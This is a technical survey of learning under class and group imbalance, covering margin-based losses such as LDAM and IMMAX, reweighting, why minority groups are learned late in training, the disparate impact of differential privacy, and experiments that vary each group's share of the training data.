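Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Scales*, derived a bound on zero-one error instead. For classes with m₊ and m₋ examples, m in total, the part that depends on the margins ρ₊ and ρ₋ is proportional to

(1/m)·√( m₊/ρ₊² + m₋/ρ₋² ).

If the two margins have a fixed sum, this is smallest when m/ρ³ is the same for both classes, so each margin is proportional to m^(1/3). With 100 and 10,000 examples, the large class gets 4.6 times the small class's margin. (This assumes that the features of both classes extend about equally far from the origin.)

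The change in the error measure explains the reversal. Zero-one error weights each class by its share of the data. Multiplying Cao and colleagues' limit for a class by n_j/n turns it into √(K·n_j)/(γ_j·n), which is larger for the larger class. Minimising the sum of these terms gives margins proportional to n_j^(+1/4), so the larger class now gets the larger margin. Cortes and colleagues' bound instead uses the square root of the sum of the squares of these terms. This is smaller than their plain sum and changes the exponent to 1/3.

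Their method, IMMAX (imbalanced margin maximization), divides score differences by the margin assigned to the correct class. Together with a penalty on large weights, it minimises the average of

log Σ_j e^((z_j − z_y)/ρ_y).

A class with a larger ρ needs a proportionally larger lead to reach the same loss. Cortes and colleagues chose the margins by cross-validation, testing candidate values on held-out data, and recommend starting the search near m^(1/3).

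### How the margin ratio changes the errors

*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* proves that, for any separable data set, changing the ratio of the two margins in a support vector machine with an intercept shifts the boundary without rotating it. If the minority's margin is τ times the majority's, the intercept rises by κ(τ − 1)/(τ + 1), where κ is the margin when both are equal. A developer could therefore get the same boundary by training an ordinary support vector machine and shifting its threshold afterwards. Neither method improves the direction of the weights, so neither reduces the overlap between the classes' scores.

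For the case that Lyu and colleagues simulated, in which the minority supplies 15% of the examples, their formulas give these errors on new data:

| Choice of margins | Minority margin ÷ majority margin | Minority error | Majority error | Balanced error | Zero-one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMAX rule, m^(1/3) | 0.56 | 34% | 2% | 18% | 6.6% |
| Equal margins | 1 | 25% | 3% | 14% | 6.4% |
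| LDAM rule, n^(−1/4) | 1.5 | 19% | 5% | 12% | 7.0% |
| √(1/minority share) | 2.6 | 14% | 7% | 11% | 8.4% |
| Lowest balanced error | 4.5 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Lyu and colleagues prove that balanced error is lowest when the two classes' errors are equal. The margin ratio that achieves this depends on the signal strength and the number of features, but for a small minority it grows roughly as √(1/π), where π is the minority's share. For classes of 100 and 10,000 examples, this gives a ratio of about 10, compared with LDAM's 3.2. Both formulas are rough guides, and in the table even √(1/π) is well below the best ratio. For some very unbalanced data, the formula for the best ratio gives a negative number, which means the best boundary lies beyond the nearest majority training examples and misclassifies some of them.

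For zero-one error, the IMMAX rule moves the boundary in the right direction here but too far. The best ratio is about 0.8, and it lowers the error by less than 0.1 percentage points compared with equal margins. In the earlier example with one feature and classes of 100 and 10,000, the rule does worse. The nearest training examples lie at −0.15 and 1.49, so the IMMAX rule puts the boundary at about 1.20. This causes about 25 mistakes per million cases, compared with 6 for equal margins and 12 for the LDAM rule. The best boundary for zero-one error, at 0.58, even gives the small class a slightly larger margin than the large one. The IMMAX rule can miss the best boundary because it minimises an upper limit on the error rather than the error itself.

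For very rare classes in high dimensions, Lyu and colleagues' theorem implies that rebalancing the margins is decisive only at intermediate signal strengths. It is unnecessary when the signal is stronger and doesn't help when it is weaker. In the intermediate range, the errors on both classes vanish if the ratio of the minority margin to the majority margin is well above (d/m)/M² and well below √(d/m), where M is the signal strength and d/m is the number of features per minority example. With 10,000 features per minority example and M = 30, these limits are about 11 and 100, ignoring constants. The boundary is too close to the minority class if the ratio is below this range and too close to the majority class if it is above.

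### Why reweighting loses its effect

Reweighting, a seemingly simpler way to protect a small class, does not change the boundary that logistic regression approaches on separable data. Wang and colleagues explain that giving an example a weight of 100 is equivalent to including 100 copies of it, and copies do not move the maximum-margin boundary.

The effect of weighting the loss fades as the weight vector gets longer. For an example well on the correct side, the loss is about e^(−u), where u is the example's distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector. Since 100·e^(−u) = e^(−(u − 4.6)), multiplying the loss by 100 is equivalent to subtracting 4.6 from u. If each class has one support vector, weighting one class by 100 moves the boundary by 2.3 divided by the length of the weight vector, which is 0.23 for a length of 10 and 0.0023 for a length of 1,000.

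The weight vector grows very slowly, so reweighting can still affect the result when training stops early. A penalty on large weights also preserves the effect of reweighting. Cao and colleagues used such a penalty, which may be why reweighting helped in their test on film reviews.

Wang and colleagues proposed replacing the exponential tail of the loss with a power, such as 1/u. With 1/u, doubling the model's weight vector halves every example's loss, so the extra importance weight on minority examples keeps its relative effect. In the limit, the classifier minimises the sum, over all examples, of the importance weight divided by the margin.

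For data with far more features than examples, they proved that the error on a balanced test set becomes small if the minority's weight is about the cube of the imbalance ratio. If the majority is ten times as large, the weight is 1,000 instead of the usual 10. In this setting, all training examples are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier can set their margins almost independently, and an example's best margin is roughly proportional to the cube root of its weight. A weight of 1,000 gives minority examples ten times the margin, and therefore ten times the influence, which makes up for there being a tenth as many. In tests on photographs, this loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points.

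### Multiplying scores instead of shifting them

A fixed handicap like LDAM's fades for the same reason as a weight if the scores can grow without limit. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, proved this for linear classifiers with a loss that combines all three kinds of adjustment, the vector-scaling loss:

ω_y · log(1 + e^(ι_y) · e^(−Δ_y·u)).

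Here ω is a weight, ι an additive handicap and Δ a factor that multiplies the score. On separable data, as the weight vector grows longer, only Δ of the three affects its final direction, because Δ multiplies a score that keeps growing. The result is a cost-sensitive support vector machine, in which the minority's margin is Δ₋/Δ₊ times the majority's. For example, setting Δ₊ = ½ for the minority and Δ₋ = 1 for the majority gives the minority twice the margin.

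The theorem does not directly cover the networks of Cao and colleagues, who fixed the lengths that would otherwise grow. It does apply to the two-class form of IMMAX with a linear classifier and a penalty that shrinks to zero, because dividing by ρ is the same as multiplying by Δ = 1/ρ. The classifier in the theorem has no intercept, so changing the ratio can also change the direction of its weights.

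Early in training, the multiplicative factors have the opposite effect. All scores start near zero, where each example's contribution to the next step is proportional to Δ, so a factor of ½ initially halves the minority's influence. To counteract this, Kini and colleagues also used additive handicaps, which work immediately. In a simulation with 100 examples, 10% of them from the minority, the combination approached the cost-sensitive support vector machine far sooner than multiplicative factors alone.

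Results for deep networks support the theorem less clearly. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, accuracy on balanced test data was 71.9% with cross-entropy, 79.6% with multiplicative factors, 80.8% with additive handicaps and 80.8% with both. When half of the classes had 100 times as many images as the other half, the figures were 62.7%, 73.3%, 78.2% and 79.1%. Additive handicaps did better than multiplicative factors in both cases, possibly because the networks had not trained long enough for the handicaps to fade. After 200 passes through the data, a network with multiplicative factors still misclassified about 7% of its training images. Kini and colleagues also tuned the adjustments on the same images they used to measure accuracy, which favours methods with more settings to tune.

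### Margins for groups

Kini and colleagues' group-sensitive support vector machine extends the approach to groups. It requires y(w·x) ≥ δ for training examples from the minority group and y(w·x) ≥ 1 for the others. Because a group has members on both sides of the boundary, a larger δ usually rotates the boundary instead of shifting it.

In the earlier example with waterbirds and landbirds, the maximum-margin boundary relied partly on the background. The vertical boundary, which uses only the bird, is 1.49 from the expected extremes of the small groups and 0.15 from those of the large groups. Setting δ to about 10, the ratio of these distances, makes the vertical boundary the solution without discarding any examples.

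In a model with two normally distributed groups, Kini and colleagues calculated how equalising the groups' true positive rates (the share of positive cases in each group that the classifier recognises) affects overall error. The ordinary support vector machine, with δ = 1, had the lowest overall error but the largest difference between the two rates. Increasing δ raised overall error but reduced the difference, which disappeared at some value of δ.

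On the Waterbirds photographs, Kini and colleagues adjusted each combination of bird and background separately, based on its number of training images. This requires knowing the background of each training image but not of new ones. Accuracy on the worst group was 68.1% with cross-entropy, 70.1% with additive handicaps, 75.4% with multiplicative factors and 76.7% with both. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which increases the weight of whichever group has the highest loss, reached 75.2% alone and 79.9% with multiplicative factors. Chaudhuri and colleagues reached 88% by retraining only the last layer on a balanced subsample, although the two teams trained their networks differently.

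### Testing the rules on images

Cortes and colleagues compared IMMAX with cross-entropy and LDAM on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. With class sizes that fell steadily and an imbalance ratio of 100, they measured these accuracies:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.7% | 70.1% | 51.2% |
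| LDAM | 95.9% | 70.4% | 52.0% |
| IMMAX | 96.6% | 71.5% | 53.5% |

IMMAX also had the highest accuracy at imbalance ratios of 10 and 200. But the researchers thinned the test sets in the same way as the training sets, so small classes have little effect on these figures. On CIFAR-10, the three rarest classes make up about 2% of such a test set. A classifier could misclassify all of their images and still reach 98%, which is higher than any accuracy in the table. Cao and colleagues' networks, trained with cross-entropy at the same imbalance ratio, classified about 70% of images correctly on a balanced test set.

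Cortes and colleagues also trained linear models to distinguish airplanes from the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy was 90.2% with an ordinary soft-margin loss, 90.4% with LDAM and 91.0% with IMMAX. If airplanes make up a tenth of the test images, a classifier that always answers "not an airplane" is 90% accurate.

*Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) proposes two families of losses for reducing balanced error. Generalized logit-adjusted (GLA) losses add a multiple of the logarithm of each class's frequency to its score during training. The method of Menon and colleagues is a special case. Generalized class-aware (GCA) losses weight each example by the inverse of its class's frequency and, like IMMAX, divide the scores by class-specific margins.

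The researchers proved bounds on how far the balanced error can be from its minimum when the training loss is close to its own minimum. If the rarest class has frequency p, the bound grows as 1/p or faster for GLA and as 1/√p for the main GCA losses. For a class with 1% of the data, 1/p is 100 and 1/√p is 10. The GCA bounds assume that all classes have the same margin, but the networks in the experiments used margins near m^(1/3).

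These margins still favour large classes, which is surprising when the aim is low balanced error. Cortes and colleagues write that a derivation similar to the one for IMMAX supports these margins in the separable case. But multiplying each class's terms in the IMMAX bound by the inverse-frequency weights gives margins proportional to m^(−1/3), which are larger for small classes. Kini and colleagues' theorem also implies that, for a linear classifier with two separable classes, the class weights in the cross-entropy version of GCA would eventually stop affecting the result, and only the margins would matter. The experiments penalised large model parameters and used a limited number of training steps, so the class weights probably still had an effect.

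At an imbalance ratio of 100, with class sizes that fell steadily, the average error per class was as follows:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.2% | 61.5% | 53.5% |
| Reweighted cross-entropy | 28.0% | 62.2% | 56.3% |
| LDAM | 26.6% | 60.4% | 52.0% |
| Logit adjustment (Menon and colleagues) | 22.3% | 56.2% | 51.4% |
| GCA | 21.9% | 54.0% | 50.7% |
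| GLA | 20.7% | 53.7% | 50.4% |

LDAM improved only slightly on cross-entropy here, and reweighting increased the error. Adjusting the scores by class frequency accounts for most of the improvement, and the new losses add a few points at most.

These test sets were unbalanced too. Balanced error corrects for this, but the rarest CIFAR-10 class would have only about 10 test images at a ratio of 100, and one at a ratio of 1,000. GCA had a slightly lower error than GLA at the higher ratio, 20.2% against 20.4% on CIFAR-10, but each figure varied by about 1.5 points between training runs. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy had an error of 38.5% at a ratio of 1,000, far below its 61.5% at a ratio of 100. A more severe imbalance should not make the task easier, so the thinned test sets probably account for at least part of the difference.

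## Why smaller groups are learned later in training

A classifier may do badly on a small group because the developer stopped training too early. Developers train neural networks in epochs, or passes through the training data, and a small group usually needs more epochs than a large one. If training stops after the network has learned the large group but before it has learned the small one, the accuracy gap looks like the result of too little data but would shrink with further training on the same examples.

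Accuracy on the group's training examples helps tell these cases apart. If it is low, longer training may help, unless the model is too simple or too heavily regularised to fit the group. If it is high but accuracy on new examples from the group is low, longer training is unlikely to help.

### Why early steps mostly help the majority

The training loss is an average over all examples, so it can be written as L = L₁ + L₀, where L₁ comes from the majority and L₀ from the minority. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of L with respect to that weight. If the minority makes up 1% of the examples, it contributes only about 1% of the slope at first.

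Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0 and should both end at 1. Only the majority's predictions depend on a, and only the minority's depend on b:

L = ½·0.99·(1 − a)² + ½·0.01·(1 − b)².

With a step size of 0.1, each step closes 9.9% of the remaining distance for the majority's weight, a, but only 0.1% for the minority's weight, b. As a result, a gets 90% of the way in about 23 steps, and b in about 2,300. After 23 steps the total loss has fallen by 98%, so training seems almost finished, but the minority's part of the loss has fallen by less than 5%. Both groups' losses eventually reach zero, so neither scarce data nor a conflict between the groups causes this gap.

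The delay can be shorter in a network with several layers. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, analysed a two-layer model in which large classes have R times as many examples as small ones. Learning to tell the small classes apart takes about √R times as long as for the large ones. They also trained an image network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. The network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits apart at step 183. With reweighting, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70. In the two-layer model, reweighting changes how soon the classifier learns each distinction but not the classifier that training eventually reaches. This fits the earlier result that reweighting loses its effect on separable data, where long training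 leads to the maximum-margin boundary.

### The early drop in minority accuracy

When the classes share weights, the minority can get worse before it gets better. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, derived the condition for this from the gradients of the two classes. A class's gradient is the list of slopes of its part of the loss. Let C be the length of the majority's gradient divided by that of the minority's, and α the angle between them. A small step lowers the minority's loss only if

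1 + C·cos α > 0.

If the two classes' gradients are equally long, the minority's loss falls whenever the angle between them is below 180 degrees. Early in training, however, the majority's gradient is longer by a factor C, which is roughly the ratio of the class sizes. If that ratio is 60, the minority's loss falls only when the angle is below about 91 degrees, so even a slight conflict between the gradients raises it.

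In an experiment with this ratio, the network recognised all of the majority class and none of the minority class within the first epoch. Francazi and colleagues then rescaled the two classes' gradients to the same length at every step. After about 200 epochs, this version performed better than ordinary gradient descent did at its best in 3,500 epochs.

Most developers train on small random batches, where rescaling is not enough. Each batch contains few minority examples, so the direction of their average gradient is noisy. Filling every batch with equal numbers of examples from each class prevented the drop in all the experiments. Francazi and colleagues stress that the ratio of the gradients drives the effect, and that class size is only one influence on that ratio. A difference in difficulty between the classes could have the same result.

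*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) gives a related explanation for linear networks, which first learn the best single output to give for every input. This output favours the more common class. That explains why rare classes are learned later, but not why a small group with the same mix of labels as everyone else would be. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026), the minority class's training accuracy typically fell to 0% before rising, but imbalance had little effect on a few data sets. The paper attributes these exceptions to well-separated classes.

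### From the majority's predictor to everyone's

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, compared the predictor that minimises the majority's loss alone, which they call stereotypical, with the one that minimises the total loss, which they call representative. They proved that, under strong imbalance, each stereotypical predictor has exactly one representative counterpart nearby, and that the distance between their weights is at most

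4τ/δ.

Here τ limits the slope and curvature of the minority's part of the loss, and δ is the smallest curvature of the majority's part near its minimum. At the stereotypical predictor, only the minority's part has a slope, of at most τ. Moving a distance r away creates an opposing slope of at least about δ·r in the majority's part, so the two slopes cancel at a distance of at most about τ/δ. The factor of 4 allows for changes in curvature. Since τ is roughly proportional to the minority's share, halving the share roughly halves the limit on this distance.

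The theorem requires the majority's loss to curve in every direction. The example with two weights does not meet this condition, because b has no effect on the majority's loss. Large networks tend to have many such flat directions. A small penalty on the weights adds some curvature, but δ is then small, and the theorem applies only if τ is far smaller than δ.

Bachoc and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the time gradient descent needs to get from the stereotypical predictor to the representative one. If the curvature of the total loss is at most Λ, the slope at a distance r from the representative predictor is at most Λ·r. The distance therefore cannot shrink faster than e^(−Λt), and reducing it to a fraction q of its starting value takes at least

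ln(1/q) / Λ.

For Λ = 1 and a step size of 0.01, closing 99% of the distance takes at least about 460 steps. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the minority, so it doesn't account for why smaller groups take longer to learn. In the example with two weights, the bound for closing 90% of the distance is 23 steps, but b needs 2,300, because the bound uses the largest curvature and the minority's learning speed depends on the smallest.

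More training also helps only if the model can fit both groups. Bachoc and colleagues illustrate their bounds with a single weight x, where the majority's loss is lowest at 0 and the minority's at c. If the minority's part of the total loss has 1% of the majority's curvature, the representative predictor is at about 0.01c. Moving there from 0 lowers the minority's squared error by only 2%.

To measure the delay in practice, the researchers trained the image network ResNet-18 on the majority alone, then continued training it on the full dataset, where the minority supplied about 3% of the photographs. Over 30 runs, the second phase took 469 epochs on average, although the predictors from the two phases had weights that differed by only 0.6% of their length.

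That starting point was deliberately bad. From a random start, the network classified 99% of the minority's training images correctly after about 140 epochs, but a run that passed through the stereotypical predictor took 600. Overall training accuracy reached 99% after about 100 epochs. Stopping then could have left a third of the minority misclassified, because the minority made up only 3% of the training images and the remaining 1% of errors could all have been in that group.

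### How much longer the minority takes

Bachoc and colleagues then measured the delay on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They kept 1%, 10%, 30% or 80% of one class's 5,000 training images and all the images in the other classes. The first three settings leave 50, 500 and 1,500 images in the reduced class, or about 0.1%, 1.1% and 3.2% of the training set. The table gives the number of extra epochs the reduced class needed to reach 90% training accuracy, as a percentage of the epochs overall accuracy took to reach 90%.

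| Network | Parameters (millions) | 1% kept | 10% kept | 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 | 450% | 275% | 166% |
| SqueezeNet | 0.7 | 270% | 203% | 150% |
| VGG11 | 9 | 291% | 171% | 114% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 | 292% | 164% | 113% |
| VGG19 | 20 | 280% | 152% | 112% |
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 157% | 86% | 68% |
| ResNet-101 | 42 | 145% | 90% | 64% |

If overall accuracy took 20 epochs to reach the threshold, a delay of 450% would mean the reduced class took 90 epochs longer. There was no delay when 80% of the class's images were kept. When only 1% were kept, ResNet-18 recognised almost none of the class for about 60 epochs. At a threshold of 99%, the delays were only 25% to 70%, partly because overall accuracy takes longer to get that high.

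Larger networks tended to have shorter relative delays, but the architectures also differ in other ways. VGG19 has twice as many parameters as VGG11, yet its relative delay was nearly the same. Each figure is an average of three runs.

These are mostly training accuracies, so they show how long a network takes to fit the minority's examples, not how well it classifies new ones. A network that has fitted 50 photographs of a class may only have memorised them. Longer training lets the network catch up on the minority's examples, but it doesn't remove the error caused by having only 50 photographs.

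The delay also appeared in datasets where the minority group had not been artificially reduced. At the 90% threshold, it was 45% on satellite images, where bluish images made up about 3% of the data, and 416% on US census data, where high-earning women made up about 3%.

The choice of training method matters too. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) studies sign descent, an idealised version of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount, however steep its slope. In the example with two weights, a and b would then arrive together. The paper gives an upper bound on the time until training can start to favour some minority at the majority's expense. Halving the minority's influence on the loss quadruples this bound for gradient descent but only doubles it for sign descent. Because these are only upper bounds, they do not prove that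 sign descent is faster on any given problem.

In a test on CIFAR-10 with some of the car images removed, average accuracy on cars early in training was 86.0% with stochastic gradient descent, which uses random batches, and 91.8% with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Accuracy on the other classes differed less, at 92.9% and 95.5%. Cars and the other classes all later reached 99% with either method. In a small language model, the loss on the rarest 5% of tokens (words or parts of words) rose throughout training with stochastic gradient descent, but rose and then fell with AdamW. However, Bachoc and colleagues had found a similar relative delay with AdamW in preliminary tests, so a faster method may help a model learn both groups sooner without removing the difference between them.

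### When privacy protection enlarges the gap

Developers who train on sensitive records sometimes use differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, so a lower ε means stronger privacy. At each training step, the usual method for neural networks shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise to their sum.

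Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on handwritten digits after cutting the training images of "8" from 5,851 to 500. Training with differential privacy lowered the network's accuracy on new 8s from 97% to 77%, but on new 2s only from 99% to 98%. Clipping gradients alone or adding noise alone lowered accuracy on the 8s only to 93%.

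A random batch of 256 images contains two or three 8s. The network learns them late, so their gradients stay large while those of other digits shrink. Differentially private training then clips these gradients, which removes most of their influence, and adds noise that is large relative to what remains. Training for more epochs did not close the accuracy gap, and every additional step weakens the privacy guarantee. A delay that longer training could otherwise fix can therefore become permanent.

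A larger group can lose more than a smaller one. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, repeated the digit experiment and added two census data sets, in which the task was to predict income:

| Data | Group or class | Examples | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 | 5,958 | 99.0% | 92.0% |
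| Digits | 8 | 500 | 92.9% | 24.9% |
| US census | men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 68.7% |
| US census | women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 88.4% |
| Dutch census | men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 64.8% |
| Dutch census | women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 72.8% |

Men lost more accuracy than women in both census data sets, although they were the larger group in one and equally numerous in the other. Their gradients were longer, which the researchers attribute to factors such as more complex data. In a simplified analysis of one batch, Xu and colleagues show that the expected error in a group's average gradient is at most

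S/(b·ε) + the average length that clipping removes,

where b is the number of the group's examples in the batch and S is the maximum length after clipping. The first term comes from the noise and is larger for small groups. The second depends on the length of the group's gradients. With S and ε both equal to 1, a group with 100 examples and gradients of length 3 has a bound of 0.01 + 2 = 2.01. A group with 10 examples and gradients shorter than 1 has a bound of only 0.1.

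For very small groups, privacy lowers accuracy whatever the training method. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, consider data with many tiny subpopulations whose labels reveal nothing about one another. If the privacy parameter ε is 0.1 and each subpopulation's label is equally likely to be positive or negative, any private learner mislabels a subpopulation with fewer than six examples at least one time in six. The learner has to give similar answers whichever label those few examples have, because otherwise its output would reveal them. They also prove that a private learner can have an overall error below 2.5% while its error on the rare subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher. Collecting more examples from each subpopulation can reduce these errors, but training for more steps cannot.

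A group's size alone does not determine how much accuracy it loses under private training. Sanyal and colleagues divided the CelebA photographs into small subpopulations in two ways, with similar sizes in both. Private training greatly widened the accuracy gap for the small subpopulations in one division but not in the other.

The effect also varies between data sets. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) found that private training significantly widened the accuracy gap on four of six data sets. An earlier study had suggested that the gap arises because developers reuse settings, such as the step size, chosen for non-private training. Choosing the settings for private training instead raised overall accuracy on all six data sets, but eliminated the additional gap on only one of the four.

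## Experiments that vary each group's share of the training data

Researchers can test whether a group's share of the training data affects a model's accuracy on that group by varying the share and retraining. They fix the total number of examples, e.g. at 10,000, and draw training sets in which the group makes up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They train the same algorithm on each set, repeat the process with several random draws, and measure the accuracy for each group on new data.

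### What the design can isolate

Comparisons of finished systems give conflicting answers because groups differ in more than their share of the data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network performed better on men than on women in three collections of chest X-rays, and links such gaps to the makeup of the training data. *CLARiTy* (2025) tested another classifier on one of the same collections and found almost no difference between the sexes, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.825 for men and 0.824 for women. The AUC is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

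The same classifier had an AUC of 0.770 for patients under 40 and 0.812 for those aged 60 to 74, although the test set contained more images of the younger patients. Several of the diseases are less common in younger patients, which may explain the difference. Comparing already trained systems can't separate the effect of disease frequency from that of the group's share of the training data.

If researchers change only the training set, each group's test images and labels stay the same, so any change in a group's accuracy must come from the training data. The experiment measures how much a group's share of that data affects its accuracy, but it does not explain a gap that remains when the shares are equal.

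Experiments that vary each group's share of the training data need to keep the total amount of data fixed. In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, training on equal numbers of men and women lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 76.0% for heart failure but raised it from 85.7% to 87.7% for coronary artery disease. Balancing also changed the size of the training sets, so these figures combine the effect of each group's share with the effect of total size.

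Fixing the total number of training examples creates a different ambiguity, because every example added from one group replaces an example from another. If X-rays of men are nearly as useful as X-rays of women for training a model to read women's X-rays, replacing one with the other has little effect on accuracy. More X-rays of either sex might still improve accuracy for both, so a small effect from changing a group's share is not evidence that the group has enough data.

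### Five data sets and 25 allocations

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf and colleagues applied this design to five data sets. They tested 25 allocations between 0% and 100%, with ten random draws for each.

| Data | Groups | Prediction | Training examples | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 photographs | animals, vehicles | moves by air or by land | 10,000 | image network |
| ISIC skin images | patients aged 55 and over, under 55 | benign or malignant | 4,092 | image network |
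| Goodreads book reviews | history, fantasy | rating from 1 to 5 | 50,000 | logistic regression |
| Online courses | up to secondary education, higher | student earns a certificate | 3,897 | random forest |
| US census | women, men | income above $50,000 | 10,771 | random forest |

CIFAR-4 consists of the birds, horses, planes and cars from CIFAR-10. The groups are animals and vehicles, and the label is whether the subject moves by air. Half of each group does, so changing the groups' shares leaves the mix of labels unchanged. In the skin images, about 31% of the older patients' lesions were malignant, compared with 8% of the younger patients', so raising the share of older patients also raises the share of cancers.

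A group's error generally fell as its share rose. The researchers also calculated overall error, weighting each group by its share of the population (for CIFAR-4, they assumed a population with 10% animals). Overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the CIFAR-4 training images, and when older patients made up less than 20% of the skin images. In the middle range of allocations, overall error changed little in any data set, but the error of individual groups could change considerably.

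Rolf and colleagues then tested whether weighting can make up for a poor allocation. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the training data. If a group makes up 10% of the population but only 1% of 10,000 training examples, each of its 100 examples gets a weight of 10. Together they count as much as 1,000 examples, but any chance quirks in those 100 also count ten times as much. More generally, the researchers prove that unless the weights already suit how much the losses vary within each group, a different allocation with different weights estimates the same weighted error with less variance.

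Importance weighting had little effect on the random forests and increased the error on book reviews. For the two image tasks, the researchers also tried group distributionally robust optimisation, which focuses training on the group with the highest loss. This reduced the groups' errors more than importance weighting did. It also lowered overall error at some extreme allocations, such as when animals made up more than 70% of the CIFAR-4 images. Both methods helped most when one group was almost absent and less at the best allocations, and neither helped as much as choosing a good allocation.

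Telling the model which group each person belongs to tended to make extreme allocations worse on the course and census data, probably because the model then has to learn group-specific parts, like the separate intercepts described earlier, from very few examples.

### A scaling law with two sample sizes

Rolf and colleagues fitted the scaling law mentioned earlier to these results and to further runs with training sets of other sizes:

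error = σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ.

n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the total from all groups. The first term shrinks only when examples from that group are added, the second shrinks when examples from any group are added, and the floor δ remains even with unlimited data. τ should be zero if a developer trains a separate classifier for each group, and σ should be zero if group membership is irrelevant to the task. Chen and colleagues fitted curves without a term for the total number of examples.

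The researchers estimated σ, τ, δ and the two exponents separately for each group:

| Data | Group | p (own examples) | Fall in first term if the group's examples double | q (all examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | animals | 0.47 | 28% | no visible effect |
| CIFAR-4 | vehicles | 0.54 | 31% | no visible effect |
| Skin images | 55 and over | 0.20 | 13% | no visible effect |
| Skin images | under 55 | 0.13 | 9% | 0.30 |
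| Book reviews | history | 0.074 | 5% | 0.37 |
| Book reviews | fantasy | 0.020 | 1% | 0.39 |
| Online courses | up to secondary | 0.14 | 9% | 0.63 |
| Online courses | higher | 0.068 | 5% | 0.61 |
| US census | women | 0.018 | 1% | 0.59 |
| US census | men | 0.21 | 14% | 0.50 |

According to these fits, halving the first term takes about 4 times as many photographs of animals, 32 times as many skin images of older patients, and about 200 times as many of younger patients. Adding photographs of vehicles had almost no effect on accuracy for animals. In the three data sets without images, the total number of examples mattered more than the number from the group itself. In the census data, adding a man's record improved accuracy for women nearly as much as adding a woman's record.

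The formula follows the overall trends, but Rolf and colleagues warn against relying on the individual constants. For the book reviews, the fitted floor was 0.41 for history and nearly zero for fantasy, although the two groups' errors were similar in size. The standard deviation of the fantasy floor was 0.72, larger than the total error. A fit this uncertain cannot show how much of a gap would remain with unlimited data.

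The fits were also an unstable guide to which data to collect next. The researchers drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews and used each one to choose how to divide a larger training set between the two groups, aiming to minimise the higher of the two groups' errors. On average, the chosen allocations did better than equal or proportional ones. But for a new set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of history reviews ranged from 0.002% to 82% across the pilot samples.

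The formula also assumes that an additional example from any group never hurts performance. In a separate test, the researchers trained on the skin data with and without images from a study called SONIC. These images all showed benign lesions and made up 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. Leaving them out raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

### Why proportional sampling is not optimal

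It may seem that a developer who cares only about overall error should sample each group in proportion to its size. The scaling law implies otherwise. Let γ be a group's share of the population and α its share of the training data, and suppose that all groups have the same exponent p. The total n is fixed, so the allocation affects only the first term, and the developer has to minimise the sum of γσ²(αn)^(−p) over the groups. At the minimum, moving an example from one group to another makes no difference, which means that γσ²/α^(p+1) is the same for every group. Each group's best share is therefore proportional to

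(γσ²)^(1/(p+1)).

For a group that makes up 10% of the population, with p = 1 and the same σ for everyone, the shares are in the ratio √0.1 : √0.9, or 1 : 3. The minority should supply 25% of the training data. The following table gives the first term of the error in multiples of σ²/n:

| Minority's share of training data | Minority | Majority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
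| 25% | 4 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

When the minority's share of the training data rises from 10% to 25%, the part of its error that depends on sample size falls by 60%, and the same part of the majority's error rises by 20%. The average across the population falls because the minority is on the steep part of its learning curve. Equal shares give the same average as proportional sampling, but without a gap between the groups.

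When σ is the same for every group, the best training share for any group of average size or smaller is at least its share of the population, whatever the value of p. How much larger it should be depends on p. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, the best share is 19% when p = 0.5 and about 14% when p = 0.2. Groups that are harder to learn should have a larger share. If the 10% group's σ² is four times the majority's and p = 1, its best share is 40%. If σ is zero for every group, all allocations are equally good.

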